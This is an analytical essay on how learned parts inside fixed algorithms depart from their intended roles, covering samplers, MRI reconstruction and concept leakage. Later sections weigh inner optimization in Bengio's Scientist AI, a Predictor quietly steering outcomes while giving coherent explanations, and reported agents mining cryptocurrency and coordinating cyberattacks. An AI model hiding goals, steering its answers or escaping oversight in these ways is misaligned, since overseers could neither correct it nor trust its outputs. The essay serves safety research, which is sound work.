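Their method builds on *Robust Stochastically-Descending Unrolled Networks* (2023), which also adds random noise to each layer's output during training and removes it afterwards. The noise makes each layer improve whatever it receives, without relying on the path earlier layers took. The noise should also make it harder for one layer to pass a faint signal to the next, although the method was meant to improve performance on unfamiliar problems.

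### Extra information in a named value

There is some evidence that stages pass faint signals to each other. *Proximal Algorithm Unrolling* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied networks for single-pixel cameras, which record the total light from a scene through a series of masks. In two leading unrolled networks, the image alternately improved and worsened over seven stages. The paper concludes that the stages do not act as proximal steps and "function more like black-box neural networks".

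They also tried cleaning up the visible flaws in one network's intermediate images, and the final image got worse. Their explanation is that the flaws carry information that later stages use, since the image is the only thing that passes from one stage to the next. This is plausible but not certain, because the cleaning may also have removed real detail or produced images unlike those the later stages were trained on.

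Their own network addresses the problem in two ways. For each training picture, they compute an ideal path from the first rough image to the true one, with each learned step moving its input part of the way, and the loss compares every stage with that path. They also give the network a separate channel for passing internal features from stage to stage. With one measurement for every ten pixels, it scored 32.51 decibels on a standard test set, against 32.15 and 32.26 for the two earlier networks, and a single set of weights handles any number of measurements. Without the separate channel, it scored 1.09 decibels less. So the intermediate images now look as they should under the algorithm, but the stages still exchange useful information that corresponds to no variable in the algorithm and that someone checking only the images would miss.

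*Concept leakage* is the same problem in networks built to be readable. A concept bottleneck model first predicts properties that humans have named, such as whether a bird has striped wings, and then predicts the species from those properties alone. Only the properties are meant to pass between the two parts, but the first part usually passes them as probabilities, which can carry more information than whether each property is present.

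Suppose two equally common species both have striped wings but different beaks, and stripes are the only named property. If the first part outputs a 98% probability of stripes for both, the second part can do no better than chance at telling them apart, and its average error, measured as a negative logarithm, is ln 2, or about 0.69. If the first part instead outputs 92% for one species and 98% for the other, its own average error rises from 0.020 to 0.052, but the second part can use a threshold of 95% to bring its error close to zero. Training that adds the two errors together will therefore favour leaking the species through the stripe probability. A test of whether the model recognises stripes will find no mistakes, since both probabilities round to yes.

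If the first part passes on only a yes or no, it can't leak the species in this way without being wrong about the stripes, an error that training would penalize and that is easy to notice. Training the first part separately and freezing it is a weaker remedy. Training then no longer rewards it for leaking, but if one species has fainter stripes, the first part will still give it lower stripe probabilities, and the second part can use the difference.

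### Right answers from wrong readings

In neuro-symbolic systems, a network translates the input into symbols, and hand-written logic works out the answer from them. If training scores only the answer, the network may learn a wrong translation that still leads to the right answer. Researchers call this a *reasoning shortcut*. The number of possible shortcuts depends on the logic and the training examples, and in simple cases one can count them.

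Suppose a network reads handwritten digits and a fixed program adds two of its readings. Assume the network gives every picture of the same digit the same reading, from 0 to 9. If training covers all pairs, including a digit paired with itself, the network can get every sum right only by reading every digit correctly. For example, two 4s add up to 8 only if the network reads a 4 as 4.

Now suppose that every training pair contains one even and one odd digit. The network can misread every digit, taking each even digit as one higher and each odd digit as one lower, and the system will still get every training sum right. For example, the network would read 4 + 3 as 5 + 2, which is still 7. But it would read 4 + 4 as 5 + 5, and the system would answer 10.

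The number grows enormously if the program reports less. Suppose it only states whether the sum is even. The readings then have to keep every digit's parity or reverse it for all ten, and in either case each digit has five permissible readings. That gives 2 × 5¹⁰ possibilities:

| What training scores | Training pairs | Readings that fit perfectly | Unintended ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sum | All | 1 | 0 |
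| The sum | One even and one odd digit | 2 | 1 |
| Whether the sum is even | All | 19,531,250 | 19,531,249 |

These figures count the solutions that fit, but training may not find them all equally easily, and some wrong solutions are easier to learn than the right one. For example, reading every even digit as 0 and every odd digit as 1 requires the network to tell apart two groups instead of ten. How much it helps to label a few digits depends on the case. One label settles the second case, but in the third it still leaves 5⁹, or almost two million, possible readings.

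The hand-written logic is correct in all three cases. The situation is the same but messier with Subramanian and colleagues' photographs, because the final answer is only true or false and many different selections of boxes lead to the right one.

### Functions that training does not keep apart

In all these systems, a designer drew the boundaries between the parts. One might hope that training also separates functions within a single network, with denoising, for example, in one set of weights and anything extra in another. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) looked for such divisions by searching for the smallest set of weights that a trained network needs for one part of its task.

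Csordás and colleagues trained networks to do two separate additions, a + b and c + d. The same weights could in principle do both, but the networks learned addition separately for each pair. In a recurrent network, removing the weights needed for the first sum reduced its accuracy to 2% and left the second at 100%. When a network had to add or multiply the same two numbers, it used partly separate weights for the two operations, with more overlap near the input and output. The researchers concluded that weight sharing depended more on where the numbers entered and left the network than on whether the operations were alike.

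More recent work finds less separation by default and a way to encourage it. In *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025) trained a small network with four inputs and four outputs, where each output depended on only one input. Ordinary training produced a network that mixed the inputs in the early layers and unmixed them later, which gives the same answers as the natural solution of four separate channels.

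Four separate channels appeared when the researchers added noise that grew with each unit's activity. The expected damage from this noise depends on a unit's activity multiplied by the squares of its outgoing weights, and keeping the channels separate reduces it. Noise of constant size does not separate the channels, because its expected damage depends only on the weights, and mixing the channels need not make the weights larger. A penalty equal to the expected damage works as well as adding the noise. Both methods need plenty of training data, and strong noise makes the answers less accurate.

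### Shifted work without a goal

These mismatches are cases of the algorithmic alignment gap. They arose where training scored only the final answer and the learned part had spare capacity or extra inputs. Narrower messages, weaker modules and losses on intermediate values usually brought the parts closer to their intended roles, sometimes lowering accuracy by two or three percentage points and sometimes raising it. The charged-particle results are a reason to test any of these remedies before trusting it, since a penalty that worked in six systems failed in two very similar ones.

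None of the experiments found a goal. The counting module detected dogs because that lowered the error on the count, and the flaws in Wang and colleagues' intermediate images, if they are signals, help to produce a better final image. Each departure can be explained as a way of fitting the training examples, or as something that fitting them did not rule out. Nothing suggests that a part chose its output to influence what someone would do with the answer. The researchers weren't testing for that, however, so their results are much better evidence that unintended computation is common than that goal-directed computation is rare.

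## How far the fixed steps correct a learned part

One reply to these findings is that a badly behaved learned part does little harm if a fixed step checks its output. Samplers support this reply best, because a theorem describes exactly what their check achieves.

### What the accept–reject step guarantees

Write p(x) for the target probability of a sample x, and q(x′ | x) for the probability that the network proposes x′ when the current sample is x. The Metropolis–Hastings method accepts the proposal with probability

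A(x, x′) = min(1, p(x′) q(x | x′) / [p(x) q(x′ | x)])

and otherwise keeps x for another step. The formula uses only ratios of target probabilities, so the code doesn't need the constant that makes them add up to one.

If the samples already follow p, the probability of being at x, proposing x′ and accepting it is

p(x) q(x′ | x) A(x, x′) = min(p(x) q(x′ | x), p(x′) q(x | x′))

Swapping x and x′ doesn't change the right-hand side. Moves from x to x′ are therefore exactly as common as moves back, a property called detailed balance, so the samples keep following p. This holds for any target distribution p and any proposal q, as Li, Sommer and Chen (2020) note in *A Neural Network MCMC Sampler That Maximizes Proposal Entropy*, so q can come from a network with any weights, as long as the code can compute q's probabilities.

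Suppose a water pump has stopped and, given the evidence, the *posterior* probability is 99.9% for a blocked pipe and 0.1% for a failed motor. A poor network proposes each explanation half the time. When the chain is at the blocked pipe, it accepts about one in a thousand proposals of the failed motor. When it is at the failed motor, it accepts every proposal of the blocked pipe. In the long run, the chain spends 0.1% of its steps at the failed motor, so the fixed step fully corrects for a network that proposes the failed motor 500 times too often.

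But a chain can preserve the target distribution without ever reaching it. If a network always proposes the current sample, every proposal is accepted and every distribution is preserved, but the chain never moves. Neklyudov, Egorov and Vetrov (2018), in *Metropolis-Hastings View on Variational Inference and Adversarial Training*, point out that training a network to maximise its acceptance rate can produce this behaviour. They avoid it by making each proposal independent of the current sample.

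Convergence also requires the chain to be able to reach every region where the target has probability. Neklyudov and colleagues ensure this with normalizing flows, which give every point some chance. How quickly the chain converges depends on how small that chance is. Brofos, Gabrié and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptation of the Independent Metropolis-Hastings Sampler with Normalizing Flow Proposals*, cite the standard bound for independent proposals. If p(x)/q(x) is never more than M, then after n steps the distance between the chain's distribution and the target is at most

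2(1 − 1/M)ⁿ

With M = 10, the network proposes each outcome at least a tenth as often as it should, and the bound falls below 0.0001 after 100 steps. As long as the network meets that minimum, the samples still come out right, whatever it computes.

### An explanation that almost never comes up

Now suppose that the blocked pipe and the failed motor each have a posterior probability of 0.5, but the network proposes the failed motor only once in a million draws. The chain starts at the blocked pipe. If the failed motor ever came up, the chain would certainly accept it, because the ratio in the acceptance formula is about a million. The chance that it doesn't come up in 10,000 steps is

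(1 − 0.000001)^10,000 ≈ 0.99

So 99 out of 100 runs never include an explanation that has a 50% chance of being true. The acceptance rate in those runs is 100%, because the network keeps proposing the blocked pipe and the chain accepts it every time.

The long-run guarantee still holds. Once the chain reaches the failed motor, it accepts a move back only about once in a million proposals, so it stays at each explanation for a million steps on average and spends equal time at both in the long run. Here M is 500,000. After 10,000 steps the bound is 1.96, barely below 2, the largest possible distance. The chance of finding the chain at the failed motor comes within one percentage point of 50% only after about two million steps.

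Importance sampling has the same problem in another form. The blocked pipe gets a weight of about 0.5 and the failed motor a weight of 500,000. In 99% of batches of 10,000 draws, the failed motor never appears, so its estimated probability is zero. If it appears once, dividing its total weight by the number of draws gives an estimate of 50, or 5,000%. The average over many batches is the correct 0.5, but no single batch comes close. Samplers often divide by the sum of the weights instead, which keeps the estimate from exceeding 100%, but a batch with one failed motor still gives it a probability of 99%.

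When there are few possibilities, a designer can fix this by hand. Suppose the code tosses a fair coin between the two explanations for one proposal in ten and uses the network for the rest. Each explanation then has at least a 5% chance of being proposed, so M is at most 10 whatever the network does. This doesn't work for large problems. A grid of 8 × 8 magnetic sites, each pointing up or down, has about 18 quintillion configurations, so proposals spread evenly over them would almost never hit a likely one.

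### Why trained proposals leave regions out

A one-in-a-million proposal may sound contrived, but a common way of training produces something close to it. Training usually reduces a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, which comes in two versions:

- forward: Σ p(x) ln(p(x)/q(x))
- backward: Σ q(x) ln(q(x)/p(x))

Both divergences are zero only when q equals p, but they penalise omissions differently. For the pump, the forward divergence is 6.2, and it grows without limit as the network proposes the failed motor less and less often. The backward divergence is 0.69 and stays there even if the network never proposes the failed motor.

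The backward version is popular because it needs samples only from the network. *Neural Importance Resampling* reports that training with it often leads to *mode collapse*, in which the network almost never proposes some likely configurations and the resampling step cannot correct the omission. The forward version made training more robust, but it needs samples from the target, which the sampler is supposed to provide, and these can be biased while the network is still poor.

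*Proximal Diffusion Neural Sampler* (2025) describes how the collapse develops in diffusion samplers. Early in training, only a few of the network's own samples land where the target has high probability, and those few dominate the loss. The network learns to produce more like them, so its next samples come from the same region. In one experiment, an existing method quickly collapsed onto a single peak and then reinforced it.

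The training objective can have a large effect on the corrected samples. Neklyudov and colleagues tested proposals on a target with six separate peaks, using the same accept–reject step throughout. 1,000 steps of the chain were equivalent to about 12 independent samples when the proposal was trained on the backward divergence, and about 401 when it was trained on the sum of the two divergences.

Hand-written proposals also miss regions. *Neural Importance Resampling* tests a case on the 8 × 8 grid where the two most likely configurations are one with all sites up and one with all sites down. A traditional sampler that makes small changes rarely crosses between them, and training that relied on it became highly unstable. The learned proposal did better in difficult cases like this.

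Engineers usually check for this problem with the *effective sample size*, which can miss it. This measure compares the importance weights and is highest, at 1, when they are all equal. In the pump example, the weights are all equal in exactly the batches that never include the failed motor. Xu (2026), in *Mode Collapse Is Cheap to Detect*, tested the measure on a target with eight peaks in 16 dimensions. Flows trained on the backward divergence reached two of the eight peaks and missed 78–87% of the target's probability, yet their effective sample sizes were between 0.91 and 0.97. Xu also built a sampler to match a single peak exactly. It missed 87% of the probability but had an effective sample size of about 0.99.

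The average of the weights estimates the total probability of the regions the sampler covers, so for the pump it would be 0.5 instead of 1, and anyone who knew the correct total would notice. But samplers usually work with targets whose total is unknown, and estimating it separately took Xu 70–280% of the original training effort. Even with the correct total, one could detect only missing regions, not a sampler that reaches every peak in the wrong proportions.

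Xu proposes a test that needs less computation. It searches for peaks from many starting points, estimates the probability under each from its height and curvature, and compares this with the share of the sampler's draws that land there. On targets with known answers, it estimated the probability the sampler had missed to within 0.001, using 2.7% as much computation as training. But the test can miss peaks too, just as the sampler can. In one case, a search from 32 starting points found only four of the eight peaks. A search a quarter of the size had found the same four, so the list looked complete, but the estimate was wrong by 0.29.

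Xu also proves that no finite number of evaluations lets a method of this kind certify that it has missed no peak, because another could lie far from every point examined. A sampler's fixed steps therefore correct for what a network proposes too often, but they may take impractically long to make up for what it almost never proposes.

### What the measurements leave unchecked

In image reconstruction, the number of measurements limits which errors the fixed step can correct. An image of 256 × 256 pixels has 65,536 values, so 16,384 independent measurements leave a null space of 49,152 dimensions, in which the image can change without affecting the fit. Running the loop for longer doesn't correct errors in the null space, whereas a longer run does eventually correct a sampler.

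Some errors there, such as blur, do not count as hallucinations. *Hallucination-Aware Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems via Robust Prior Updates* (2026) reserves the term for content that the reconstruction procedure adds or greatly amplifies, that looks like meaningful structure, and that the measurements do not justify as faithful to the true image. *Data-Consistent Learning of Inverse Problems* (2026) favours networks that, like Shi and colleagues' method, act only on the null space, but says that hallucinations consistent with the data are "to some extent, unavoidable".

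Suppose two realistic images both fit the measurements, and the distance between them is d. Any reconstruction must be at least d/2 from one of them, and either could be the true image. *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues, 2026) builds on this to show that if a method's outputs are realistic and fit the data, it can't invent or lose a detail larger than the greatest difference between two realistic images that the measurements fail to separate. The paper also proves that methods with some otherwise desirable properties, such as giving nearly the same image when the noise changes, will get some smaller details wrong.

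The danger can be smaller than the number of free directions suggests, because few of the images that fit the data are realistic. Iagaru and colleagues trained networks to restore handwritten digits of 28 × 28 pixels from blurred 12 × 12 versions, so at least 640 of the 784 directions are free. But a network trained without noise restored the first 100 test digits almost perfectly, including kinds of digit left out of its training. No two digits in the collection had exactly the same small version. With noise, similar small versions became hard to tell apart, and the networks trained with it produced hallucinations, more of them at the higher noise level. One of these networks restored a 4 as a 9 that still fitted the input to within the noise.

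They then used brain scans from fastMRI, a public collection, with one-eighth of the usual sampling. They took a detail from one scan, kept only the part of it that the measurements can't detect, and blended it into another scan. This gave pairs of images with nearly the same measurements. When they added or removed blood vessels, or added a cyst, the altered scans looked realistic, but a standard reconstruction network returned almost the same picture for both scans in a pair. If the altered scan had been the patient's true anatomy, the network would have missed the cyst. A substantial part of one larger mass did affect the measurements, and once they removed that part, the rest looked quite different from the original mass. Comparing the reconstruction with the measurements could therefore catch some important errors of this kind.

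For a larger test, they made 2,000 pairs by swapping the ventricle, a fluid-filled space in the middle of the brain, between scans. They kept the 1,686 pairs whose measurements were similar enough and whose reconstructions fitted the data well enough and were close enough to each other. In most pairs, the larger of the network's two possible errors was above the minimum, which is half the difference between the images, but of the same order. Because these pairs were artificial, they show that the measurements allow such errors, but not how often the errors happen in hospitals.

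Iagaru and colleagues quote a clinical study that compared standard MRI scans with faster ones reconstructed by a commercial deep-learning system. Image quality was as good or better in 95.7% of the fast sequences, yet 84.8% contained new artifacts, and in 27.3% artifacts were more pronounced. In two patients, new marks in the temporal lobes could have been mistaken for disease, but other scans from the same examinations confirmed that there were no lesions there. Some of the artifacts may have come from the faster scanning rather than the network.

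Iagaru and colleagues suggest a way to test a suspicious detail without the true image. A radiologist can replace the detail with ordinary tissue, keeping only the part of the change that lies in the null space. If the edited image still looks realistic, the scan is not enough to establish that the detail is there. The test works only when the physics of the scanner is known and linear, and someone has to choose which detail to test.

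### Choosing among acceptable answers

Many checks test only whether an answer is good enough. Suppose hand-written code accepts any delivery route that takes less than 30 minutes, and ten routes qualify. A network that always proposes the one past a particular shop will pass every time. The code limits the delivery time but doesn't affect which of the ten routes the driver takes. The check also doesn't show whether the network learned this habit from its training examples or chose the route to bring the shop customers.

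The accept–reject step is stricter than the delivery check because it takes into account the probability each candidate should have. If the target gave the ten routes equal probability, a long enough run would use them equally often, even if the network proposed one much more often than the others. Fitting an image to its measurements is more like the delivery check, since every image that fits passes.

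According to an online summary of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Scientist AI's training objective has a single optimal solution, which more computing power brings closer. Raymond D, a commenter on the summary, objected that the system would still be free to fill in details that people don't know. It might choose between several models of the world that fit the data, each with its own consistent set of answers to all our questions. Raymond D added that people couldn't tell whether a sufficiently superintelligent system was doing this.

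The strongest reply is that the optimum takes into account every theory that still fits the data, rather than settling on one. Bengio and colleagues require an objective that is zero only when the Predictor gives the full posterior probability for every query. In the pump example, suppose the two explanations are equally likely, and flushing the pipe has a 90% chance of restarting the pump if the pipe is blocked and a 10% chance if the motor has failed. The correct answer to whether flushing will work is then 50%. A Predictor that settled on the blocked pipe would give 90%, which is wrong even though its theory fits all the evidence. If the objective were the forward divergence, it would be 0.51 for this answer and zero for the correct one. At the optimum, the data and the prior, which is the set of probabilities the designers assign before any data, fully determine the balance between theories.

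The reply is weaker when computation is finite, and a unique optimum is not enough to make it hold. The backward divergence also has a unique optimum, yet Xu's flows, which were trained on it, missed most of the target.

The missing penalty can't come from the data alone either. If both theories give the recorded evidence the same probability, a loss computed only on those records will be the same whether the Predictor represents one theory or both. The penalty has to come from comparing the theories, which requires the neglected one to be proposed during training. In Scientist AI, the Explainer is largely responsible for proposing it. If the Explainer proposed the failed-motor theory once in a million attempts on average, there would be a 99% chance that 10,000 attempts during training would never produce it.

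Rare disagreements also add little to the loss. Suppose the objective averages the forward divergence over all queries, and the two theories disagree on one query in a million. Giving the wrong answer there adds about 0.0000005 to the average. Training could stop with a very low loss and leave that answer at 90%, even if that query is the one that matters.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They assume, rather than prove, that the Predictor converges to the posterior on the queries it will receive in use. They note that even then, it may be overconfident on rare queries after any finite amount of training. They recommend safety margins and withholding an answer when uncertainty is large, but leave measuring the uncertainty due to limited computation for future work. Such margins help if someone knows how large the error could be. In the pump example, the error is 40 percentage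 points, and a Predictor that has never accounted for the failed motor may not indicate that its answer is uncertain.

The reply holds with a finite budget in some cases. If engineers can list all the theories, as they might for the faults of a simple pump, fixed code can calculate the posterior and compare the Predictor's answers with it. If the list is too long for that but the design guarantees every theory a reasonable share of the proposals, the bound with M gives the number of steps needed. Nobody has such a list for theories about the world in general, and Xu's result suggests that a search that finds no further theories is weak evidence that none exist.

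## Whether training would put goal-directed computation in a learned part

A large denoiser could contain a search that picks pixels for their effect on a radiologist, and the gradient step would leave some of the search's effect in the image. But training won't produce such a search just because the denoiser could contain it. Training changes the weights in small steps that lower a loss, so it would produce a goal-directed search only if small steps led to one and the search lowered the loss or accompanied something that did.

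### When a search inside the network pays

In *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues describe two ways to get good outputs. Training can tune rules that the network then applies, or it can produce a network that searches for a good output each time it runs. A few simple rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so it doesn't need search. Most games of chess and Go reach positions that never came up in training, and a search can handle each one as it arises.

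They measure this work in bits, where one bit halves the set of remaining candidates. Suppose that training supplies P bits in total, and that the task has N kinds of case, each needing a completely different response. A search that supplies x bits at run time uses up f(x) of training's bits. Each case then gets

(P − f(x))/N + x

because training has to spread its remaining work over all N kinds, while the search works only on the case at hand. For example, let P be 1,000 and let a 10-bit search cost 200 bits to build. With 10 kinds of case, each gets 100 bits without the search and 90 with it. With 100 kinds, each gets 10 without the search and 18 with it. This is only a toy model, as Hubinger and colleagues stress, but it shows why varied tasks might favour search.

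A search can also store many answers compactly. Listing every turn through a long maze takes more space than a short, general maze-solving program. If training favours networks with short descriptions, training on even a single maze might produce a general maze solver.

The network must also be flexible enough to implement a search. Training might never reach one through small improvements, because half an optimisation algorithm may be useless. Memory makes search easier, and a penalty on running time makes training less likely to produce it. Hubinger and colleagues also suspect that tasks involving people favour inner optimizers, because people often plan, and a network that can work out someone else's plan may be able to reuse the same machinery to make its own.

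### Comparing the denoiser, the message function and the proposal

N counts cases that need completely different responses, so it need not be large for a denoiser, even though every noisy photograph is new. The same denoising rules work on different pictures. For example, smoothing flat areas while keeping sharp edges works for both faces and houses. A search could still help a little, since the formula for the proximal step describes a minimisation over images. A denoiser that learned to carry out this minimisation would be an inner optimizer, but it would search for a plausible image close to its input. To search for an image that leads to a second scan, it would need a model of the clinic. When the training set consists of photographs with artificial noise, such a model would use up weights without reducing the error.

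A message function for molecules would benefit even less from search, because it handles one pair of neighbouring atoms at a time. If the designer trains the network to find shortest routes, the task requires a search, but the rounds of message passing can perform it, much as hand-written search does in a chess program, so each message only has to pass on a distance. Controlling a robot is different, because the reward depends on the results of the robot's movements.

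Search would probably help the proposal network more than the other learned parts. The best proposal for the hiker's route takes later sightings into account, so the network has to work out which paths reach a bridge in time. It could memorise the good paths if training always used the same map, but if the map changed each time, a network that searched it would probably do better. This search would still be inference about a walk that is already over.

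Scientist AI's Explainer and Predictor meet more of the conditions. They must handle questions about almost anything, including what people will do, and they would presumably be large. Predicting whether a chess player will win, for instance, requires some looking ahead.

| Learned part | Would search help with the intended role? | What it would search for | Does the loss depend on effects in the world? |
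|---|---|---|---|
| Denoiser | A little | A plausible image near the input | No |
| Message function for molecules | Hardly | Nothing obvious | No |
| Message function for a robot | Yes | Movements that earn reward | Yes |
| Proposal network for inference | Often | Explanations that fit later evidence | No |
| Explainer and Predictor | Yes | Explanations, and the plans of people they predict | No, if training follows the design |

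Training can therefore reward search without rewarding goals. In the rows for inference, a search would help the network find the answer, but the loss doesn't reward the network for any effects the answer has afterwards.

### Why gradient descent may not favour search

Another view is that we shouldn't expect much inner search of any kind. The compression argument assumes that training rewards short descriptions, but gradient descent may do so only weakly. Engineers fix the network's size before training starts, so a compact solution doesn't reduce the computation needed to run it. They also fix the number of layers, and a network with 50 layers can do only about 50 operations in sequence, however many it does in parallel. Evaluating each candidate uses computation that could have gone to better rules of thumb. On this view, training usually produces a large collection of such rules and no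 search.

The argument is weakest for tasks with few regularities to exploit, such as random mazes and perhaps the hiker's maps, where no rule of thumb can replace searching for a path. It also relies on a narrow meaning of search, in which the network compares many complete candidates. People solving hard problems consider few complete solutions and spend most of their effort on subproblems and analogies, which might fit a limited budget better. A system can also steer towards an outcome without comparing candidates, as a thermostat does by reacting to the difference between the actual and the chosen temperature.

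Experiments with transformers have undermined some sceptics' earlier claim that neural networks could hardly run an explicit optimisation algorithm internally. However, the algorithm in those experiments reduces a prediction error within a single pass, so it resembles the hand-written loop in image reconstruction, which searches without being goal-directed. The experiments on trained parts described earlier didn't look for inner search, so the arguments on both sides about those parts are still mostly theoretical.

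### Goals that nobody specified

*Goals Without Authors*, an essay from LawZero, the nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio founded to develop Scientist AI, uses the term *implicit agency* for goal-directed behaviour that the designers did not specify. It traces this behaviour to two stages in the training of language models. Models first learn to predict text written by people, who often write in pursuit of goals. Reinforcement learning then rewards outputs that lead to good results. LawZero cites a report by Alibaba researchers that an AI agent had connected to an outside computer and used the company's processors to mine cryptocurrency. Bengio's September 2026 post, *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, describes more recent incidents in which agents coordinated towards goals that nobody had specified, including cyberattacks.

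Neither source is present when engineers train a denoiser on photographs. The people in the pictures may have goals, but the network learns what their skin and clothes look like, and its loss doesn't depend on what anyone does with the denoised image.

A loss can contain a milder kind of preference. Fornasiere and colleagues count a system as goal-directed if it favours one outcome over another, all else being equal. By their standard, a classifier has no preference if it is trained in the usual way, but it has one if its designer gives double weight to one class. Making missed tumours count double in a denoiser's loss would give the denoiser a preference in the same sense. That preference would concern the picture, and would not by itself give the network a preference about what the doctor does next.

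### Training without a signal from consequences

The Predictor is a harder case than a denoiser because people wrote most of its data. Bengio and colleagues address imitation by converting texts into attributed statements, and reward by using consequence-invariant training. Under the latter, the loss, the weight updates and the choice among saved versions of the Predictor may not depend on the real, predicted or desired effects of using its answers. The Predictor may still learn to forecast consequences, including those of its own answers. If one of its forecasts moves a market, engineers may include that event as an ordinary record in the data for a later training run.

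People who train denoisers normally follow this rule without thinking about it, but it is easy to break. For example, a hospital might train five denoisers on the same photographs and keep the one whose images led to the fewest repeat scans. Each denoiser's training loss would be harmless, but the hospital would have selected a denoiser for its effect on radiologists.

The formal version of the rule uses symmetries. If the prior is symmetric between two futures, such as heads and tails on a future coin toss, one can swap them throughout the model. Consequence-invariant training gives a Predictor and its swapped counterpart the same loss and equally likely updates.

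Bengio and colleagues illustrate the idea with a number that starts at 0 and goes up or down by one at each step. The number goes up with whatever probability the Predictor announces, as long as that probability is between 25% and 75%. A Predictor could exploit this to bring the number to 3 by announcing 75% whenever the number is below 3 and 25% whenever it is above. It would then announce 75% at both 1 and −1. But up and down are interchangeable in this example, so a Predictor that respects the symmetry and announces 75% at 1 has to announce 25% at −1, which rules out this way of steering.

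The symmetry doesn't prevent steering towards 0, because swapping up and down leaves 0 where it is. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this and note that the strength of the protection depends on how many such symmetries exist. They require the training process to respect the symmetry, but not the Predictor itself during training, since even random errors would break it. Training therefore doesn't favor a Predictor that steers, though it might still produce one by accident.

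### The bound on dangerous Predictors

The theorem limits the probability of such an accident. The designers first choose a harmful event, such as the system escaping human oversight. A Predictor counts as *dangerous* if using it behind the guardrail raises the log-odds of that event by more than a chosen amount, compared with never releasing an answer. All possible Predictors fall into *loss bands*, each containing those with nearly the same training loss. At every step of training,

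P(the Predictor is dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

Suppose a network's weights are set at random many times, and the resulting networks are grouped into bands by their loss. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous networks in any band. C_bad is a limit on how many times larger training can make the dangerous share within a band. If R_shell is one in a billion and C_bad is 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous network is at most one in a million.

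In each band, the dangerous share of the Predictors that training produces is at most C_bad times the dangerous share among random networks, and that random-network share is at most R_shell. The overall probability is the average of the training shares, weighted by how often training produces a Predictor in each band, so it is at most C_bad × R_shell.

Bengio and colleagues prove the inequality on the assumption that a finite C_bad exists, but they don't prove that the product of C_bad and R_shell is small. A finite C_bad can still be too large for the bound to be useful. If R_shell were one in a billion and C_bad were one billion, the bound would be 1, which holds for any probability. They argue that C_bad should be small because no training signal points towards danger, and that R_shell should be small because danger requires many coordinated errors. Neither number can be computed directly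 in practice. People trying to break the system could refute a proposed R_shell by finding many dangerous Predictors in a narrow band, but failing to find them would not confirm it.

The definition of danger adds two assumptions. It measures harm by the Bayesian posterior, so a Predictor that counts as safe can still cause harm if the data are too poor for the posterior to reflect a hazard. Even a perfect Predictor could also give many answers that are each acceptable but harmful in total, and Bengio and colleagues assume that this total harm stays below the limit.

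The bound covers dangerous behaviour, whatever its cause. A Predictor counts as dangerous if its errors raise the risk above the limit, whether they come from an inner optimizer or a blind spot. A small bound would therefore show that dangerous behaviour is unlikely, which may matter more in practice than the absence of goals. It would not show that the network has no goals, because an inner optimizer that never raises the risk above the limit doesn't count as dangerous.

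### Twenty errors with a single cause

The argument for a small R_shell begins by multiplying small probabilities. Bengio (2025), in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, gives the example of Go. If one move in a hundred is good and a player needs a hundred good moves to win, choosing at random wins with probability 0.01¹⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰. In the 2026 paper's example, the Predictor is the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Seriously harming 100 healthy users might require 100 wrongly approved replies to each of them, or 10,000 errors in total. If each error has a probability of 1%, the probability of all 10,000 is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

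Bengio and colleagues call the 1% illustrative. Their theorem doesn't assume that errors are independent, but a figure like 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ depends on that assumption. Suppose that harm requires twenty errors, each with a probability of 0.1. If the errors are independent, the probability that all twenty occur is 10⁻²⁰. But if one network in a thousand has a feature that causes all twenty, the probability is about 10⁻³, which is 10¹⁷ times higher. The probability of each individual error rises only from 0.1 to about 0.101, so someone who measured the errors one at a time would probably miss the difference.

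*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) makes the same point about safety techniques. If ten techniques each have a 0.1 probability of failing, the probability that all ten fail is 10⁻¹⁰ when the failures are independent and 0.1 when they always coincide.

When a learned part uses the same weights for every call, its outputs have shared causes. In the hospital example, the Predictor might underestimate harm whenever someone describes an action as routine maintenance, and this one error could let a whole series of patches through. The Go example is also less reassuring than it looks. A trained Go network's hundred good moves are not a hundred separate accidents, because the same weights evaluate every position. This brings back the compression argument, that training could favor a search procedure because it is a compact way to produce many coordinated choices.

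Bengio and colleagues have a partial reply. A Predictor that underestimated every harm would do badly on the safety questions that their design requires in training, so its loss would be too high for the low-loss bands, where training is supposed to end up. This doesn't necessarily reduce R_shell, the largest share in any band, but a sharper version of the theorem weights each band by how often training visits it.

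A Predictor could have a narrow habit and still have a low loss, because wrong answers to rare questions add very little to the average loss. Bengio and colleagues would expect most Predictors with a similar loss to have scattered errors that don't support any one plan. That is plausible, but it depends on how errors correlate in real networks, which the multiplication doesn't establish.

They reply that any link in training between a good fit and a harmful pattern has to arise by accident, and that C_bad includes its effect. This is correct, but it doesn't make C_bad small, because an accidental link can also be systematic. If companies' reports regularly play down the risks of routine maintenance, and the Predictor doesn't learn to allow for this, fitting the reports more closely could strengthen the same tendency in the Predictor without any signal from consequences.

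A shared cause that is already common among random networks counts towards R_shell instead. The paper's appendix estimates the dangerous share geometrically. In the simplest case, a Predictor's errors are equally likely to point in any of d independent directions, and they cause harm only if a large part of the total squared error lies in m particular directions. With d = 1,000, m = 10 and a threshold of one tenth of the squared error, the dangerous share is below 10⁻³¹, and it shrinks as d grows.

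Bengio and colleagues warn that this advantage can collapse if the harmful errors lie along flat directions, where the loss hardly changes and many networks are found. Their value for d is also open to question. They take it to be roughly the number of possible queries, which is astronomically large, but a network can answer far more queries than it has weights, so its answers can't all vary independently. Their appendix includes a correction term for the difference between real random networks and the idealised geometry, but nobody has shown that this term stays small for a network that reuses its weights across queries.

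### An optimizer that the explanations don't reveal

Bengio and colleagues don't claim to have ruled out an inner optimizer. They concede that the network could contain beliefs it can't express in the Explainer's human-readable statements. The remaining concern is that an optimizer in the Predictor's weights could give generally coherent explanations while steering the answers that matter for safety.

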